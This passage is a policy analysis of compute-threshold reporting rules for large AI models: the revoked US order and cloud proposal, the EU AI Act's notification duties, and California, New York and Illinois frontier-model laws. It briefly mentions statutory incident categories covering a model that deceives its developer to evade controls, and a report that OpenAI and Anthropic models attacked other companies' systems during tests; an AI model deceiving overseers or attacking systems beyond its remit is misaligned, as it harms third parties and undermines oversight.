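Commerce had published the other proposal on 29 January 2024. Under it, companies that rent out servers, a service known as infrastructure as a service, would report to the government when a foreign customer used American machines to train a large model that could help with cyberattacks. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined this reporting duty with an older plan to make cloud companies verify the identity of all their foreign customers.

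The older plan, which called for identity checks on people renting American servers, came from Executive Order 13984, which Trump signed on 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended. Foreign hackers were renting these servers for theft or espionage and moving to new ones before investigators could identify them. The Commerce Department first sought public comments in September 2021 and received 21. Most commenters who discussed the burden expected the checks to be costly, and some doubted that they would stop skilled attackers. Biden's 2023 order added the reports on AI training.

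The cloud proposal also had a different legal basis from the developer duty. It relied mainly on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president economic powers during a national emergency that originates largely abroad. In 2015, President Obama had declared an emergency over cyberattacks. In a message to Congress about the 2023 order, published as *House Document 118-75*, Biden described such attacks as a continuing "unusual and extraordinary threat", the wording the statute requires.

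The proposal would have required a cloud company to report any past or future transaction it knew of that "could allow" a foreign customer to train a model of the relevant kind. This requirement was broader than one covering only training that had taken place. It would have partly compensated for cloud companies' limited view of what customers do with the chips, but it would also have led them to report customers who rented a large cluster for something harmless.

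Resellers created another difficulty, because when a foreign firm rents servers from an American company and rents them out again, the American company may not know the final user. The order therefore required cloud companies to cut off any foreign reseller that did not report its own customers' training runs. Resellers would also have had to verify their customers' identities and keep records of their names, addresses, payment methods and IP addresses.

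The interim limit for cloud reports combined the two main limits, so a model counted only if its training took more than 10^26 operations and ran on a cluster capable of 10^20 operations per second. A foreign customer who rented a cluster half that size for 58 days would have fallen outside the definition, although an American developer who did the same would have had to report under the first duty. Commerce proposed that the Secretary later set more suitable technical conditions and update them as needed.

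Commenters criticized this proposal more than its purpose. The i2Coalition (2024), which represents internet infrastructure companies, said the rule had "fatal flaws" and expressed "grave concerns" about the harm to businesses, users who value their privacy and ultimately national security. The technology policy think tank ITIF, in *Comments to the Department of Commerce Regarding the Use of US IaaS* (2024), supported the goal of keeping foreign hackers off American servers but argued that the proposed measures would be ineffective.

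In *Comment on BIS Request for Comment*, Feldgoise and Dohmen of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology supported the customer identification half of the proposal as an important step, despite its limitations. They advised Commerce to delay the AI reports until allies had adopted matching rules. Otherwise, a customer who wanted to hide a training run could rent chips from a provider in another country, and the United States would lose the business without gaining the information. The advice is convincing for customers who have something to hide, but for the rest, reports from American providers alone would still have shown which foreign developers depended on American chips.

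### The revocation and what remained

Trump revoked Biden's order through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, the first day of his second term. Some papers wrongly attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which he signed three days later. Trump gives the number as 14148 in a letter to the Speaker of the House dated 17 March 2025, which introduces the White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The text in the Federal Register (2025) lists Biden's AI order among dozens of other revoked measures.

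The statement of purpose in Executive Order 14148 accuses the previous administration of "inflationary, illegal, and radical practices" and then discusses diversity programmes, border policy and climate regulation. The order does not criticise AI reporting, whether for its thresholds, its burden on developers or its use of the Defense Production Act.

The revocation ended the instruction to collect the information but left most of the underlying powers in place. The Defense Production Act is still law, and the 2012 order that gave Commerce its survey powers is not on Trump's list. Commerce could therefore still survey AI companies if it could connect the survey to the national defence. Executive Order 13984, the source of the identity checks for cloud customers, is not on the list either, and Trump confirmed in his letter that the national emergency over cyberattacks remains in effect. Commerce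 would have a firmer basis for finishing the identity checks than for requiring the AI reports, which Biden's order had added.

Executive Order 14148 instructed two White House officials to review everything agencies had done under the revoked orders and to take steps to rescind, replace or amend it where appropriate, but the order did not itself withdraw the two proposed rules. AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the developer and cluster rule as not final in November 2024, in its entry on the *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models*. Its entry on the *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the cloud rule as proposed in March 2025, two months after the revocation. No final version of either rule is known, and it is unclear whether Commerce has formally withdrawn them. Proposed rules are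 not binding, so neither one requires companies to report.

### Arguments over the order and its revocation

The order was meant to cover models that companies were still planning, and its reporting thresholds were so high that they covered few or no existing models in 2024. The first of the planned models were arriving when Trump revoked the order, and Kumar and Manning expect dozens more by the end of 2028. The United States thus ended the reporting requirement at about the time it would have started to provide regular information on finished models.

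The burden on companies is a weak argument for the revocation, at least on Commerce's figures. About 5,000 hours a year is little for companies of this size, and the rule would not have required them to delay a release or publish a trade secret. The burden would have grown with the number of covered models, but Commerce could have raised the reporting thresholds. The risk to confidential information is a more serious objection. Details of training plans, cluster locations and the protection of model weights would be very useful to a foreign intelligence service, and the rule would have collected them in one place. Commerce called the information "extremely sensitive" and asked for advice on storing it.

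Confidentiality also makes the benefits hard to judge, because nobody outside the government can tell whether the survey revealed a dangerous model or changed an official's decision. Supporters of the order can reasonably argue that the government needs to know about large training runs before it can respond to them, but they can't point to a published case in which the reports helped.

A better argument for the revocation concerns the order's legal basis. If the government wants permanent reports on AI safety from private companies, including those that sell nothing to the armed forces, Congress can pass a law requiring them. A statute could set penalties and limit how the information is used, and a new president could not revoke it on the first day in office. This is a good reason to replace the order with a law, but a weaker reason to revoke it before one exists. Until then, the government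 has to rely on voluntary disclosure, and a company that expects its test results to alarm officials has the least reason to share them.

In 2026, Trump's administration returned to some of the same tasks in Executive Order 14409. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* describes the order's provisions on advanced models as an expansion of voluntary oversight.

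## Notification and documentation under the EU AI Act

The European Union put its reporting duty into a statute, the AI Act, which requires a company that trains one of the largest general-purpose models to tell the European Commission how much compute the model takes. Since August 2026, the Commission can fine companies that don't. The duty falls on the provider, meaning whoever develops a model, or has another company develop it, and places it on the EU market under its own name. Providers based outside the EU have the same duty.

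Suppose a developer plans a language model with 200 billion parameters and 7 trillion training tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, pre-training will take 8.4 × 10^24 FLOP. The developer also plans to spend 1.4 × 10^24 FLOP on reasoning training and 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP on having another model write practice texts, and will keep only the best tenth of those texts.

### Two thresholds

The Act applies to general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that show significant generality and can competently perform a wide range of tasks. This definition has no measurable threshold, so the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat a model as probably general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 FLOP and it can generate language, or images or video from text. The Commission based this compute figure on estimates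 for eight existing models with 600 million to 3.8 billion parameters. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The indication is rough. For two of the eight models, the Commission worked from chip hours and assumed the chips ran at 50% of their peak speed, well above the 38% to 43% that Meta achieved with Llama 3.1. At 30%, the share Sevilla, Heim and colleagues suggest for large language models, the estimate for one of the two would drop from just over 10^23 to 6.5 × 10^22 FLOP. This imprecision matters little, because the guidelines allow exceptions in both directions. A model that can only transcribe speech is not general-purpose even if its training took 10^24 FLOP. AlphaGo Zero took about 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP but would fall outside the indication because it produces board moves rather than language.

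Heavier duties apply to general-purpose models with systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, a model belongs to this class if it has "high impact capabilities", or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. High-impact capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model has them if its cumulative training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, a tenth of the threshold in the revoked US order. The Commission's question-and-answer page *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes 10^25 as an initial threshold meant to capture the most advanced models, and says that the models in the class may change as technology advances and society adapts.

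The presumption uses a fixed compute threshold to represent a standard that changes as models improve. As developers train larger models, more of them will exceed 10^25 FLOP without being among the most advanced.

### What counts towards the total

As a general rule, the European Commission's guidelines count all compute that contributes to a model's capabilities. They then exclude several kinds of work that large developers routinely do. For the invented developer, with some plausible figures added for the excluded work, the calculation looks like this:

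| Planned work | FLOP | Counts towards 10^25 |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 8.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Reasoning training | 1.4 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing practice texts that the developer keeps | 0.12 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Writing practice texts that it throws away | 1.08 × 10^24 | Yes |
| Training a reward model | 0.3 × 10^24 | No |
| Safety tests and other evaluations | 0.1 × 10^24 | No |
| Experiments that only taught the staff something | 1 × 10^24 | No |
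| Total that counts | 11 × 10^24, or 1.1 × 10^25 | |

Without the discarded texts, the total would be 9.9 × 10^24 FLOP, and the presumption would not apply. The Commission counts them because the developer could not have selected the best texts without generating the rest.

However, a developer need not count the compute used to generate synthetic data that is publicly accessible. Under this wording, the hypothetical developer could bring its total back down to 9.8 × 10^24 FLOP by publishing all its practice texts. The Commission made this exception because a developer may be unable to tell synthetic texts from other public texts. That reason is sensible for a company that collects its data from the internet, but a company that generated the texts itself knows they are synthetic.

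Under the guidelines, a developer that starts training from the weights of an older model that took 9 × 10^24 FLOP must add all 9 × 10^24 to its total. A developer that instead uses distillation, training a new model to imitate the older one, can leave that compute out and so can still produce a capable model below the threshold.

Providers may estimate compute from the hardware or from the model's design, the two standard methods, or use any other method they judge accurate to within 30% of the figure they report. They must document their assumptions. All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision. With a 30% margin, the true value behind a reported 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP could be anywhere from 7.7 × 10^24 to 1.4 × 10^25, so the developer can't be certain that its model will exceed the threshold. The guidelines resolve this by basing the duty to notify on the estimate.

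### Notice within two weeks

Article 52 requires a provider to notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after its model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met". The Commission reasons that companies set aside compute for large training runs well in advance, so its guidelines expect a provider to estimate the total before pre-training starts. If the estimate is above 10^25 floating-point operations, the provider has to notify the Commission within two weeks. If it is lower, the provider has to keep monitoring its use of compute.

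In the notice, the developer must state the amount of compute to two significant figures and explain how it estimated it. The hypothetical developer would report 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP. Unlike the 2023 US order, the EU notice requires the amount itself, so it is a compute reporting requirement in the strict sense, and the Commission can use the figures to rank the models developers report.

The two-week deadline is shorter than the quarterly reporting interval that the US Commerce Department proposed, but a large cluster can perform 10^25 operations in less time. A cluster at the reporting threshold in the US order, running at 40% of its peak speed, would take about three days. A developer that decided on such a run at short notice could finish it before the deadline, though it would then have to explain why it did not notify "without delay".

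A model can also pass the 10^25 FLOP notification threshold after its release. Suppose a developer releases a model trained with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and a year later gives it another 2 × 10^24 FLOP of reasoning training. Under the guidelines, providers should monitor compute over a model's entire lifecycle, including after release, so the developer should notify. But the Act's preamble describes cumulative compute as covering work to improve a model "prior to deployment", so a provider could argue that later training does not count. Only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the disagreement authoritatively.

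The duty is also tied to the EU market. The Act's definition leaves out models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before releasing them. A developer that never intends to release a model may therefore not have to report it, even though Sastry and colleagues warn that a model could do harm inside the company that built it. The guidelines narrow this gap by treating internal use as a release if the use is essential to a product or service for others or affects the rights of people in the EU.

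### Arguing that a model poses no systemic risk

With its notice, the developer can submit arguments that its model, as an exception, does not present systemic risks, but it bears the burden of proof. In its guidelines, the European Commission asks for actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises providers to add details such as the number of parameters, the training data and techniques, and the tools the model will use. The Commission will consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold when it assesses these arguments. The developer of a model at 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would have a fairly good case, because many models have used more compute.

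A developer that notifies the Commission before training has no results to support its arguments against classification, and scaling laws forecast a model's practical abilities much less reliably than its loss. It may not be able to argue convincingly until the model exists. Contesting the classification does not suspend any of the duties that come with systemic risk, such as evaluating the model and protecting it against theft. They end if the Commission informs the developer that it accepts the arguments. The developer must notify the Commission again if the facts behind that decision change substantially.

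A provider also cannot avoid the classification by pointing to its safeguards. The Commission considers that a model with good safeguards still poses systemic risks, and that the provider must keep assessing and reducing them.

Heim and Koessler recommend looking more closely at a model before applying the full duties. The EU applies them as soon as a model exceeds the threshold, and a closer look can only lead to their removal. This makes it less likely that a dangerous model is overlooked, but a developer whose model exceeds the threshold and is not dangerous must do more than submit a form and run a few tests.

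The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as having systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. Mishcon de Reya's *Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models with Systemic Risk* lists the criteria in Annex XIII of the Act, starting with the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data, and the amount of training compute. The provider can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons. Designation is how the Act addresses distillation and small models that outperform large ones. But providers do not have to notify the Commission of models below 10^25 FLOP, so it has to find these models by other means.

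### Who sees the compute figure

Every provider of a general-purpose model must keep technical documentation, whether or not the model passes 10^25 FLOP. *Annex XI* (2024) requires this documentation to include the computational resources used for training (for example, in FLOP), the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. A provider that does not know the energy consumption may estimate it from the compute used.

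Training the invented model with 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP would take about 7.7 million chip-hours on H100s running at 40% of their peak speed. A cluster of 20,000 H100s draws about 25 megawatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip, so the training would use an estimated 10 gigawatt-hours or slightly less before cooling. The same training would use more electricity on older chips. An official would therefore learn little from an energy figure calculated this way beyond what the compute figure already showed.

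According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the provider gives this documentation to the AI Office only on request, and national authorities can have the AI Office request it on their behalf. Companies that build products on the model receive a separate set of documents.

| Information | Who receives it | Training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Notice under Article 52 | The Commission | Required, with the method |
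| Arguments against classification | The Commission | Part of the assessment |
| List of models with systemic risk | The public | Not required |
| Technical documentation | The AI Office on request, and national authorities through it | Required, with training time and energy use |
| Documents for companies that build on the model | Those companies | Not among the items in the FAQ |
| Summary of training content | The public | Not required |

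Article 52 requires the Commission to publish and update a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets. A reader could learn from the list that a model either passed 10^25 FLOP or received a designation, but not necessarily which. The compute figure itself stays with the authorities. *Article 53*, in the European Commission's online edition, applies the Act's confidentiality rules to the documentation, including any trade secrets in it. In the guidelines, the Commission promises the same protection for data it obtains through supervision and enforcement.

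Article 53 exempts some models below 10^25 FLOP from this documentation requirement. The exemption covers models released under a free and open-source licence if the provider also publishes the weights and information on the model's architecture and use. It does not apply to models with systemic risk. The AI Office can determine the number of parameters from the weights, but not the number of training tokens, so it may be unable to calculate an exempt model's training compute.

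Article 53 also allows the Commission to specify how providers should measure compute and energy, so that the figures are comparable and verifiable. The guidelines specify the method for compute only loosely. LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), citing an internal note seen by the news service MLex, lists energy reporting among the Commission's lower priorities for that year.

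### The one-third rule for modified models

Many companies take a finished model and train it further. The Act does not specify when such a company becomes a provider with duties of its own, so the European Commission's guidelines supply a rule. The company becomes the provider of the modified model if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Suppose that another company modifies the invented developer's model:

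(1.1 × 10^25) ÷ 3 ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

The company becomes a provider if the modification takes 5 × 10^24 FLOP, but not if it takes 10^24 FLOP. As a provider, it has to notify the Commission, because the original model has systemic risk and the modified one is presumed to have it too. Its technical documentation only has to cover the modification.

The company may not know the original figure, since the original provider does not have to publish it. If the company cannot find out or estimate the figure, the guidelines use the legal threshold instead. The limit is then a third of 10^25 FLOP, or about 3.3 × 10^24, for a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 for other general-purpose models. A company that uses 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP on the invented model is therefore a provider only if it cannot find out or estimate the original figure. The two limits differ much more for bigger models. If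 the original took 6 × 10^25 FLOP, the limit is 2 × 10^25 for a company that knows this and about 3.3 × 10^24 for one that doesn't.

A relative limit makes sense because training a larger model on the same additional data takes more compute. The Commission expects a modification this large to change a model significantly, in ways the original provider could not reasonably foresee. It acknowledges that few modifications currently meet the criterion.

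Evidence from reasoning training suggests that a limit of a third of the original model's training compute is too high to catch every important change. The reasoning training that produced most of R1-Zero's mathematical ability used only about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training. If another company had done this training on DeepSeek's base model, it would have stayed below the limit.

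The rule can also leave no one required to report a large model. Suppose one company trains a model with 9 × 10^24 FLOP and another adds 2 × 10^24. The total is 1.1 × 10^25 FLOP, the same as for the model in the first example. But the first company stayed below 10^25 and the second used less than a third of the original amount, so on these figures neither has to notify the Commission. The Commission could still look at such a case individually, because the one-third rule is only an indication.

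### Disputes over the threshold

The 10^25 threshold was in the Act before its articles had their final numbers. Algolia's *Article 52a* reproduces an undated earlier draft with nearly the same wording as today's Article 51, including the Commission's duty to amend the threshold. The draft does not show who proposed the number or who opposed it during the negotiations.

Wouter Seinen, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons, later objected that the approach did not appear technology-neutral, which had been the standard for European technology laws. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany pushed for a higher threshold to ease the burden on their own companies. Experts including the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio also supported revising the threshold and giving companies a way to rebut the classification.

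The Commission can change the threshold without a new law by adopting a delegated act, which can amend non-essential parts of legislation. Article 51 requires it to do so when necessary for the threshold to reflect the state of the art, for example because of algorithmic improvements or more efficient hardware. The Commission can also add benchmarks and other indicators.

The Commission made reviewing the compute threshold a priority for 2026, according to an internal note described by LexisNexis. But in April, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that the Commission had not committed to an update, although EU governments and experts had urged one and tens of models were likely to pass the threshold in the coming months. The consolidated text of 27 July 2026, which includes that year's amendments to the Act, still sets the threshold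 at 10^25.

A threshold of 10^26 FLOP would have covered about two of the roughly 30 models that Kumar and Manning counted above 10^25 in April 2025. The case for raising the threshold is stronger in the EU than it would have been under the US order, because developers who cross it in the EU have to do more than file a report. Developers of models that are no longer among the most advanced can already contest the classification, but each of them has to prepare a case and the Commission has to examine it.

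Raising the threshold also has a drawback, because training methods keep improving and a higher threshold would exempt models more capable than those the legislators had in mind. This is acceptable if the aim is to examine only the most advanced models, and it fits the Act's definition of high-impact capabilities. To examine every model above a certain level of danger, the Commission would have to rely more on designation or keep the threshold where it is.

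### Enforcement since August 2026

The duties for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025. Providers that were then training or planning a model above the threshold for later release in the EU had two weeks to notify. Those with models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, so it falls under the later deadline, even though its training compute was nearly four times the threshold.

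For the first year, the Commission could classify models but could not enforce the duties. On 2 August 2026, it gained the power to demand information, evaluate models, order providers to withdraw them from the market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A provider that fails to notify the Commission risks a fine, and the Commission can still designate the model once it finds out.

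The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information later that month, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, or on 29 August according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers, writes that the AI Office now expects companies to have checked whether their models meet the criteria for general-purpose AI and systemic risk. For most companies, this means calculating their training compute. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions about their safety duties.

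Mondaq describes two sets of requests. One concerned security, independent evaluations and the monitoring of models after release. The other went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training content and had not taken part in informal talks with the AI Office. In Mondaq's account, neither set was about training compute, though the Commission can use the same power to demand the documentation that contains the compute figure.

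On 11 October, Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported that the Commission was reviewing replies to its information requests from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese. The requests did not mean that any company had broken the law. The Commission did not name the recipients at first, but cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen* identifies OpenAI and Anthropic as two of them. Both had admitted that their models attacked other companies' systems during tests. The Commission's early enforcement has thus concentrated on copyright and model behaviour more than on training compute.

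No official count of notifications is known, and it is unclear how far the Commission has carried out its duty to publish a list of models with systemic risk. Without the count and the list, outsiders cannot tell whether providers are reporting every model above 10^25 FLOP. The AI Office has opened a whistleblower channel, which may matter more for the notification duty than for most others, because a developer's own staff are often the only people who know how much compute a model took.

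## Compute as a threshold only: US states, South Korea and bills before Congress

In California, New York and Illinois, the three US states that regulate the largest AI models, developers have to work out their training compute but do not have to report it to the state. The state laws apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026. Developers that cross the threshold have duties such as publishing safety documents, reporting accidents or sending the government the results of their safety work.

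If a developer plans to use 9 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 2 × 10^25 for reasoning training, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, so the state laws apply and the developer has to prepare the documents. With only 5 × 10^24 operations of reasoning training, the total would be 9.5 × 10^25, and the developer would have no duties under these laws, so it wouldn't have to send the states its calculation. An official who hears nothing from a company can't tell whether it trained no large model, stayed just below the threshold or miscounted. An undercount of 5% could put a covered model below the threshold, and the European Commission accepts estimates with a margin of 30%.

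### From SB 1047 to SB 53

California's legislature passed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in August 2024. It combined the 10^26 threshold with a $100 million cost test. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers were to calculate the cost using the average market price of cloud computing. A company with its own chips would therefore have counted the price of renting them.

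Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller, specialized ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it ignored whether a model would be used in a high-risk setting. Hooker had raised the first objection earlier that year. The second resembles how the OECD judged risk in 2019, by what a system decides and for whom.

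The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, tried again with SB 53, which became law on 29 September 2025. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025) describes it as a move away from direct rules on how developers operate and towards transparency and reporting. SB 53 kept the compute threshold, although the governor had criticized the focus on large models. The main change was to what developers must do once they cross it. A crude threshold is easier to defend if the developer of a harmless model only has to publish some documents.

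### One definition in three states

California's SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. A foundation model must have broad training data, general output and the ability to adapt to a wide range of tasks. A model that only analyses proteins would fall outside this definition however much compute was used to train it, and the states have no lower threshold for biology like the one in the 2023 federal order.

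The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, also known as SB 315, define a frontier model in almost the same words. (The online copy of the Illinois act has lost the superscript and gives the threshold as "1026" operations.)

All three state laws add up the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. Because reasoning training relies on reinforcement learning, a developer can't treat it and pre-training as separate runs and stay below the threshold with each. The US Commerce Department's 2024 proposed rule left open whether developers could do this.

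The laws also do not mention the compute used to generate synthetic training data, train reward models or train the larger model behind a distilled one, and they prescribe no method for estimating compute. The European Commission's guidelines cover all of these points. A developer in California must decide them itself, and because it does not file the figure, officials will not normally review its decisions.

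The laws also leave a gap when two companies each do part of a model's training. In California and New York, a frontier developer is someone who has trained or started to train a frontier model and has used, or intends to use, more than 10^26 operations on it. If one company trains a model with 9 × 10^25 operations and publishes its weights, and another adds 2 × 10^25, the finished model has taken 1.1 × 10^26 operations, but neither company has used more than 10^26, so probably neither is a frontier developer. The EU's one-third rule has a similar gap at a tenth of the scale. The Illinois definition is shorter, and under it the state could more easily argue that the company that finished the model is responsible.

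Because intended compute counts, a company becomes a frontier developer as soon as it starts a large enough training run.

### What developers publish and file

Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. The report has to include the developer's website and a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages it supports, the kinds of output it produces, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. None of these items concerns the model's size or training.

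Heavier duties apply to large frontier developers, those that had more than $500 million in gross revenue, including their affiliates' revenue, in the previous calendar year. They must publish a safety framework describing how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks, protect unreleased model weights and respond to accidents. The laws define a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with weapons of mass destruction, certain serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model that evades control.

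The framework must also explain the thresholds at which the company considers a model's capabilities potentially catastrophic. The company chooses these thresholds itself, as in the Seoul commitments. The states therefore use compute to identify the developers and rely on capability assessments to determine which precautions a model needs. This is close to the two-stage approach that Heim and Koessler recommend, except that the developer carries out both stages.

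| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties begin | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for the disclosure statement, January 2028 for the framework and audits |
| Deadline for reporting a critical safety incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Summaries of risks from internal use | Normally every three months | Normally every three months | Normally every three months |
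| Disclosure statement about the company | None | Every two years | Every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Training compute figure | Not required | Not required | Not required |

Critical safety incidents include deaths or injuries after someone steals a model's weights or the developer loses control of it. They also include a model deceiving its developer to get around controls in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. An incident that poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury has a 24-hour deadline in all three states.

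The summaries of risks from internal use are the closest thing in these laws to regular reporting on unreleased models. A large developer that uses a frontier model only internally must still send the state a summary of any assessment of the catastrophic risks from that use. However, the assessment is the company's own, and the summary need not include the model's size or how the company trained it. The EU's AI Act covers internal use less directly, since its duties depend mostly on placing a model on the market.

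Illinois passed its law in July 2026. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the third such state law and considers its yearly independent audit a significant step beyond the laws of California and New York. The Illinois law also requires large developers to provide the summaries in their transparency reports in a machine-readable format, so that others can more easily verify claims about their models.

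### How a state could still obtain the compute figure

New York and Illinois could probably obtain the compute figure without a new statute. Both states forbid a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Large frontier developer disclosure* (2026) lists the company's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons as contents of the statement. But the statement must also contain "all the information required by the office", meaning the new office in the state's financial regulator that administers the law. The Illinois act has the same wording for its emergency management agency. Either authority could therefore add a question about training compute to the form.

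A company could object that the listed items all concern its identity and ownership, and that a question about its models is different in kind. In New York, the office has a stronger answer, because another section allows it to consider additional reporting requirements that would "facilitate safety and transparency". That section's examples are information after an accident, plans and protocols, and the safety frameworks themselves. A training compute figure would fit reasonably well among them.

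Without such a question, the state learns little about training from the disclosure statement. New York must publish a list of the companies that have filed. A reader can infer that a listed company has trained or begun to train at least one model above 10^26 operations and that it had more than $500 million in revenue. The list does not identify the model, and a company that starts three more large training runs the following year has to file again only if the information about the company changes. The 2023 federal order would have required the company to report each of those runs.

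The Illinois audit could also bring compute figures to someone outside the company. Auditors check whether a large developer has complied with the rules on frameworks and transparency reports, and the developer must give them access to all materials reasonably necessary for this. To check that the company published a report for every frontier model, an auditor has to know which of its models took more than 10^26 operations, and so may well ask for the compute records. The state might not see the figures, because it receives the audit report with redactions. A developer that wrongly considers all its models too small would also escape the audit, because it would not hire an auditor.

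California's Department of Technology must review the definitions every year, starting by 1 January 2027. It must consider whether a developer can tell before training that the law will apply, how simple the test is, and whether people outside the company can verify the result. A compute threshold meets the first criterion well and the second fairly well. It meets the third poorly as long as developers keep their compute figures secret, so the department has a good reason to recommend disclosure.

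The department can only recommend changes. The legislature has to adopt any new definition, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. An earlier version of the bill, described in an analysis for the California Legislature, would have let the state's Attorney General adjust its scope. California's procedure is therefore slower than the EU's, where the Commission can change the threshold by delegated act.

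### Revenue, spending and distilled models

The test for the heavier duties changed repeatedly during drafting. MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* describes a version of SB 53 that used the 10^26 threshold without any dollar amount. The final law added the $500 million revenue test. In the law's findings, the legislature states that it aims to track the most advanced systems without burdening smaller companies behind the frontier. It also acknowledges that smaller companies' models may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that new legislation may then be necessary.

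According to Mondaq's *New York Enacts Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, New York's original law, which Governor Kathy Hochul approved in December 2025, applied to developers that had trained at least one frontier model and spent more than $100 million in total on computing for such models. It also covered smaller models that a developer distilled from a frontier model, if the computing for the smaller model cost more than $5 million.

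The distillation rule covered models far below the general threshold. If an H100 rents for $1.80 an hour, $5 million buys about 2.8 million chip-hours. At 40% of peak speed, the chips would perform

(2.8 × 10^6) × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^24 operations,

or a twenty-fifth of 10^26. Of the laws discussed here, this was the only one with a specific answer to the problem that a small model can inherit its abilities from a much larger one. It was not a complete answer, because a company that distilled someone else's model and never spent $100 million on frontier models would still have been exempt.

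Hochul had made her approval conditional on changes that brought the law closer to California's, according to Davis Polk's *New York joins California*. The 2026 amendment dropped the distillation rule and replaced the spending test with California's revenue test. It also cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The maximum will be $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. Illinois General Assembly records show the same maximum fines in the version of SB 315 that the chamber sent on for final passage.

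Revenue is easier to check than spending on compute, especially for a listed company, and it does not depend on the price of chips. But it can be a poor guide to what a young company is able to build. A start-up that earns $100 million a year and spends $400 million of its investors' money on training frontier models would have been a large developer under New York's original test. Under the amended law, it only has to publish the basic transparency report, report critical incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. It does not need a safety framework, and in Illinois it would not need an audit.

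Heim and Koessler's estimate of $70 million for a run of 10^26 operations suggests that such companies can exist. There are probably few of them now. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that only a handful of models exceed the threshold, but cites projections of about 30 by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Kumar and Manning's median forecast of 81 by the end of 2028 falls between the two. As more companies can afford a run of this size, the revenue test will exempt more of them from the heavier duties, and the compute threshold will exclude fewer developers.

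Crowell & Moring conclude that the three laws apply to a developer anywhere if users in California, New York or Illinois can access its models. In practice, this includes every major frontier developer.

### Early findings on the state laws

California's law is the only one of the three with a record to study. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a November 2026 report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace with Scott Singer as lead writer, treats SB 53 as a way to produce evidence for later policy. Companies know most about their own models, so the law relies on them to design their risk management and disclose the reasons for it. Government bodies are then supposed to verify the companies' claims.

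Carnegie's contributors consider the law a critical first step. They recommend that California improve its ability to evaluate models and ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They also consider which companies the law should cover to be one of the early choices that will shape California's approach for years. During or after work on the report, one contributor moved to the state office that receives the incident reports and another moved to Anthropic, so some of them have a professional interest in the law's success.

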